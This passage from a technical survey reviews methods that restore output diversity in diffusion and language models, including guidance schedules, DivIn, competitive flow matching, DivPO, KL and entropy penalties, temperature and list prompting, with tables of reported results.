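| Middle interval only, γ = 4.5 | 0.632 / 0.506 | 0.734 / 0.588 | 0.2687 |
| Rising linearly during sampling | 0.652 / 0.541 | 0.733 / 0.621 | 0.2673 |

Matching the variance at each noise level improved both precision and recall with one encoder and worsened both with the other, so its effect on coverage is unclear. The interval and the rising schedule raised recall with both encoders but somewhat reduced precision and adherence to the prompt.

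Much of that gain could come from weaker steering, because lowering the constant scale to 2.4 gave similar results to interval guidance on this model. The constant scale had an FID of 15.6 and a CLIP score of 0.2680, and the interval had 15.8 and 0.2687. The earlier ImageNet curves are better evidence for interval guidance because they compare many scales. In a blind study with 41 people, the interval and the rising schedule also received lower ratings than both variance-matched settings.

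Backour and colleagues suggest that guidance reduces variety because errors in its predictions push neighbouring samples in the same direction. The same pair of predictions guides every sample, so neighbours share these errors, and stronger guidance amplifies the push. When they gave neighbouring samples shared random errors in a simple test, the samples gathered in fewer groups, much as they do under strong guidance. If this is right, some of the loss of variety is an unintended side effect of the method.

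### Better starting noise

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, change the random noise from which each image starts, without changing the guidance. Their method, DivIn, has the model estimate the finished image from pure noise, once with the prompt and once without. Over 1,000 prompts, starting noise that gave a larger distance between the two estimates tended to lead to less diverse images (correlation −0.4).

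DivIn therefore draws starting noise z from a tilted distribution that favours a small U:

$$p_{\text{start}}(z) \propto p(z)\,\exp(-\tau U(z))$$

where p(z) is the usual Gaussian and τ sets the strength. In practice, one step moves the noise toward a smaller U, pulls it slightly toward zero and adds fresh randomness. The last two parts keep it similar to ordinary noise.

The table shows results for ImageNet classes on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby.

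| Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage metric | Vendi score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guidance | 0.833 | 0.503 | 0.596 | 4.27 | 16.7 |
| DivIn | 0.825 | 0.569 | 0.597 | 4.69 | 16.2 |
| Interval guidance | 0.826 | 0.564 | 0.597 | 4.59 | 15.5 |
| Both | 0.825 | 0.576 | 0.599 | 4.73 | 15.9 |

DivIn raised recall by 0.066, while precision fell by only 0.008 and generating an image took only about 3% longer. However, the coverage metric hardly changed for any of the methods, and recall can rise merely because generated images spread out. The images became more different from one another, but there is little sign that they came close to more of the real ones.

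Pushing harder also brings back the tradeoff. Raising τ from 0.6 to 1 increased recall to 0.607 and lowered precision to 0.807.

### Training that keeps alternatives apart

Retraining the generator gives better evidence that the tradeoff is not fixed. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies the training of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Ordinary training teaches the network a single direction for each noisy image, averaged over all the pictures it could become. Peng and colleagues add a random code as an extra input. During training, the network makes eight predictions for the same noisy image, each with a different code, and only the best prediction is used to update the network. Different codes can then come to produce different pictures.

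This extra training used less than 3% of the computation of the original training. Without guidance, at a recall of 0.67, FID fell from 11.2 to 7.2, while more ordinary training brought no improvement. The difference was larger with guidance, where a combined distance over six sets of image features fell from 19.2 to 5.9 at the same recall (lower is better).

Stronger guidance steadily reduced the original model's recall. After the new training, stronger guidance improved quality with little or no loss of recall, and in some settings recall rose. Much of this model's usual tradeoff between quality and recall therefore came from how it was trained and sampled. The main tests used ImageNet classes, which are much simpler than text prompts.

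*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its method produced the requested class more reliably than two alternatives and also had the highest recall.

### Preference pairs that reward unusual answers

For language models, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in four steps:

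1. The model writes many answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. Answers near the top score form one group and answers near the bottom form another. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the groups are answers above 7 and answers below 3.
4. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most ordinary answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

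Training then uses the usual DPO loss on these pairs. An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as unusual.

In one test, models invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. Diversity in this test is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. "Online" training uses new answers that the model generates as it trains.

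| Model | Different values | Valid format | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.7% | 97.3% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods, so the relative gain is more than sixfold. In a second test, where models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with 6.4% lower quality. The advantage shrank when an unchanged Llama model turned the keywords into stories. At the same threshold, stories written from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's, and their quality was about 2% lower.

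These are creative tasks, where almost any unusual answer is acceptable. DivPO can reward a rare answer only if it appears among the samples and the reward model scores it highly. With 100 samples per prompt, as in the keyword test, an answer with a 1 in 1,000 probability is missing from the samples about 90% of the time.

### Penalties that protect unlikely answers

Replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with a forward one protects rare answers better, but only up to a point. Suppose the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by at least Δ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the other answers together then keep at most

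$$\frac{\beta}{\Delta}\,\big(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best})\big)$$

of the probability. This limit shrinks in proportion to β, much more slowly than a lower-scoring answer's share does under reverse KL.

Experiments give mixed results on whether the diversity preserved by forward KL is worth the drawbacks. In *The Choice of Divergence*, training with forward KL produced several styles of solution, while reverse KL produced one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which forward KL gave the most diversity but lower accuracy.

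An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out that the reverse KL penalty already contains one, along with a term that favours the reference model's likely answers. If developers add a further bonus of weight η, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\Big)$$

With η = β, two equally good answers that start at 99% and 1% end at about 91% and 9%. Neither KL penalty alone would change their ratio. Requiring a minimum entropy leads to the same formula, with η just large enough to meet the requirement.

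But the entropy bonus also weakens the steering, here by half, and makes unlikely bad answers more probable along with unlikely good ones. It also does little to protect any particular case. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes only about 0.007 to the entropy, so a model can drop that answer and make up the difference with slightly more varied wording.

How much a strong KL penalty hurts performance varies widely between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a penalty with β = 0.3 to replay, in which a small model is trained again on correct solutions it found earlier. On a meal-planning task called PantryPlan, the penalty gave more diversity (0.93 against 0.56) and a slightly higher pass@8 (0.83 against 0.80). On a mathematics task it also gave more diversity, but pass@8 was only 0.21, against 0.82 with replay. However, replay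 can only preserve solutions that the model has already found.

### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Sampling at temperature T changes the probability of each next word from p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). A higher T makes unlikely words more common, whether or not they make sense. The table illustrates this with a rare answer that depends on the choice of one word, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in a tuned model. At every other position, one suitable word has 99% of the probability and 1,000 unsuitable words share the rest.

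| Temperature | Chance of the rare answer | Chance of an unsuitable word at each position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 15,000 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 2,200 | 32% |
| 2 | 1 in 320 | 76% |

Raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before it makes the rare answer common. Lanchantin and colleagues found that quality dropped sharply when they raised the temperature on the invented people, and Yue and colleagues' trained model trailed its base model even when its output was equally random. Drawing more samples at a normal temperature keeps the text readable but wastes most of the effort, because a narrowed model keeps returning to the same few answers, as *PRISM* (2026) notes.

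### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can ask for a list instead of one answer, so that the model has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that such lists were more varied than separate samples, at comparable quality and with the same budget.

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, asks a model for the probability of each answer as well as the answers themselves. Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all answers, on questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized sampling covered 93.8% of the valid answers and the plain request covered 92.4%. With GPT-4o,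 the plain request did better, at 92.8% against 87.2%.

Prompting needs no training, but it can only bring out what the tuned model retains. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) copies some layers of the original pretrained model back into the tuned one. This increased diversity while keeping precision high, and it still helped when combined with verbalized sampling.

### Few tests on rare cases

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* counts valid answers, which comes close to a direct test of coverage. The main results for interval guidance, autoguidance, variance matching, DivIn and Peng and colleagues' training method are general scores, not counts of named rare groups. Kim and colleagues, however, counted women and men in each occupation when testing their modified guidance.

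Overall scores can hide large shifts between groups. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method made ImageNet pictures much more realistic and left the coverage metric almost unchanged, at 0.66 compared with 0.67. At high guidance scales, however, the method produced some classes much more often than others, and the researchers had to rebalance the images to compare FID fairly.

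Tests of downstream failures are even less common. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that verbalized sampling produced more varied safety test scenarios for agents that operate computers. The main results for the image methods and DivPO include no test of a second system trained on the more varied output.
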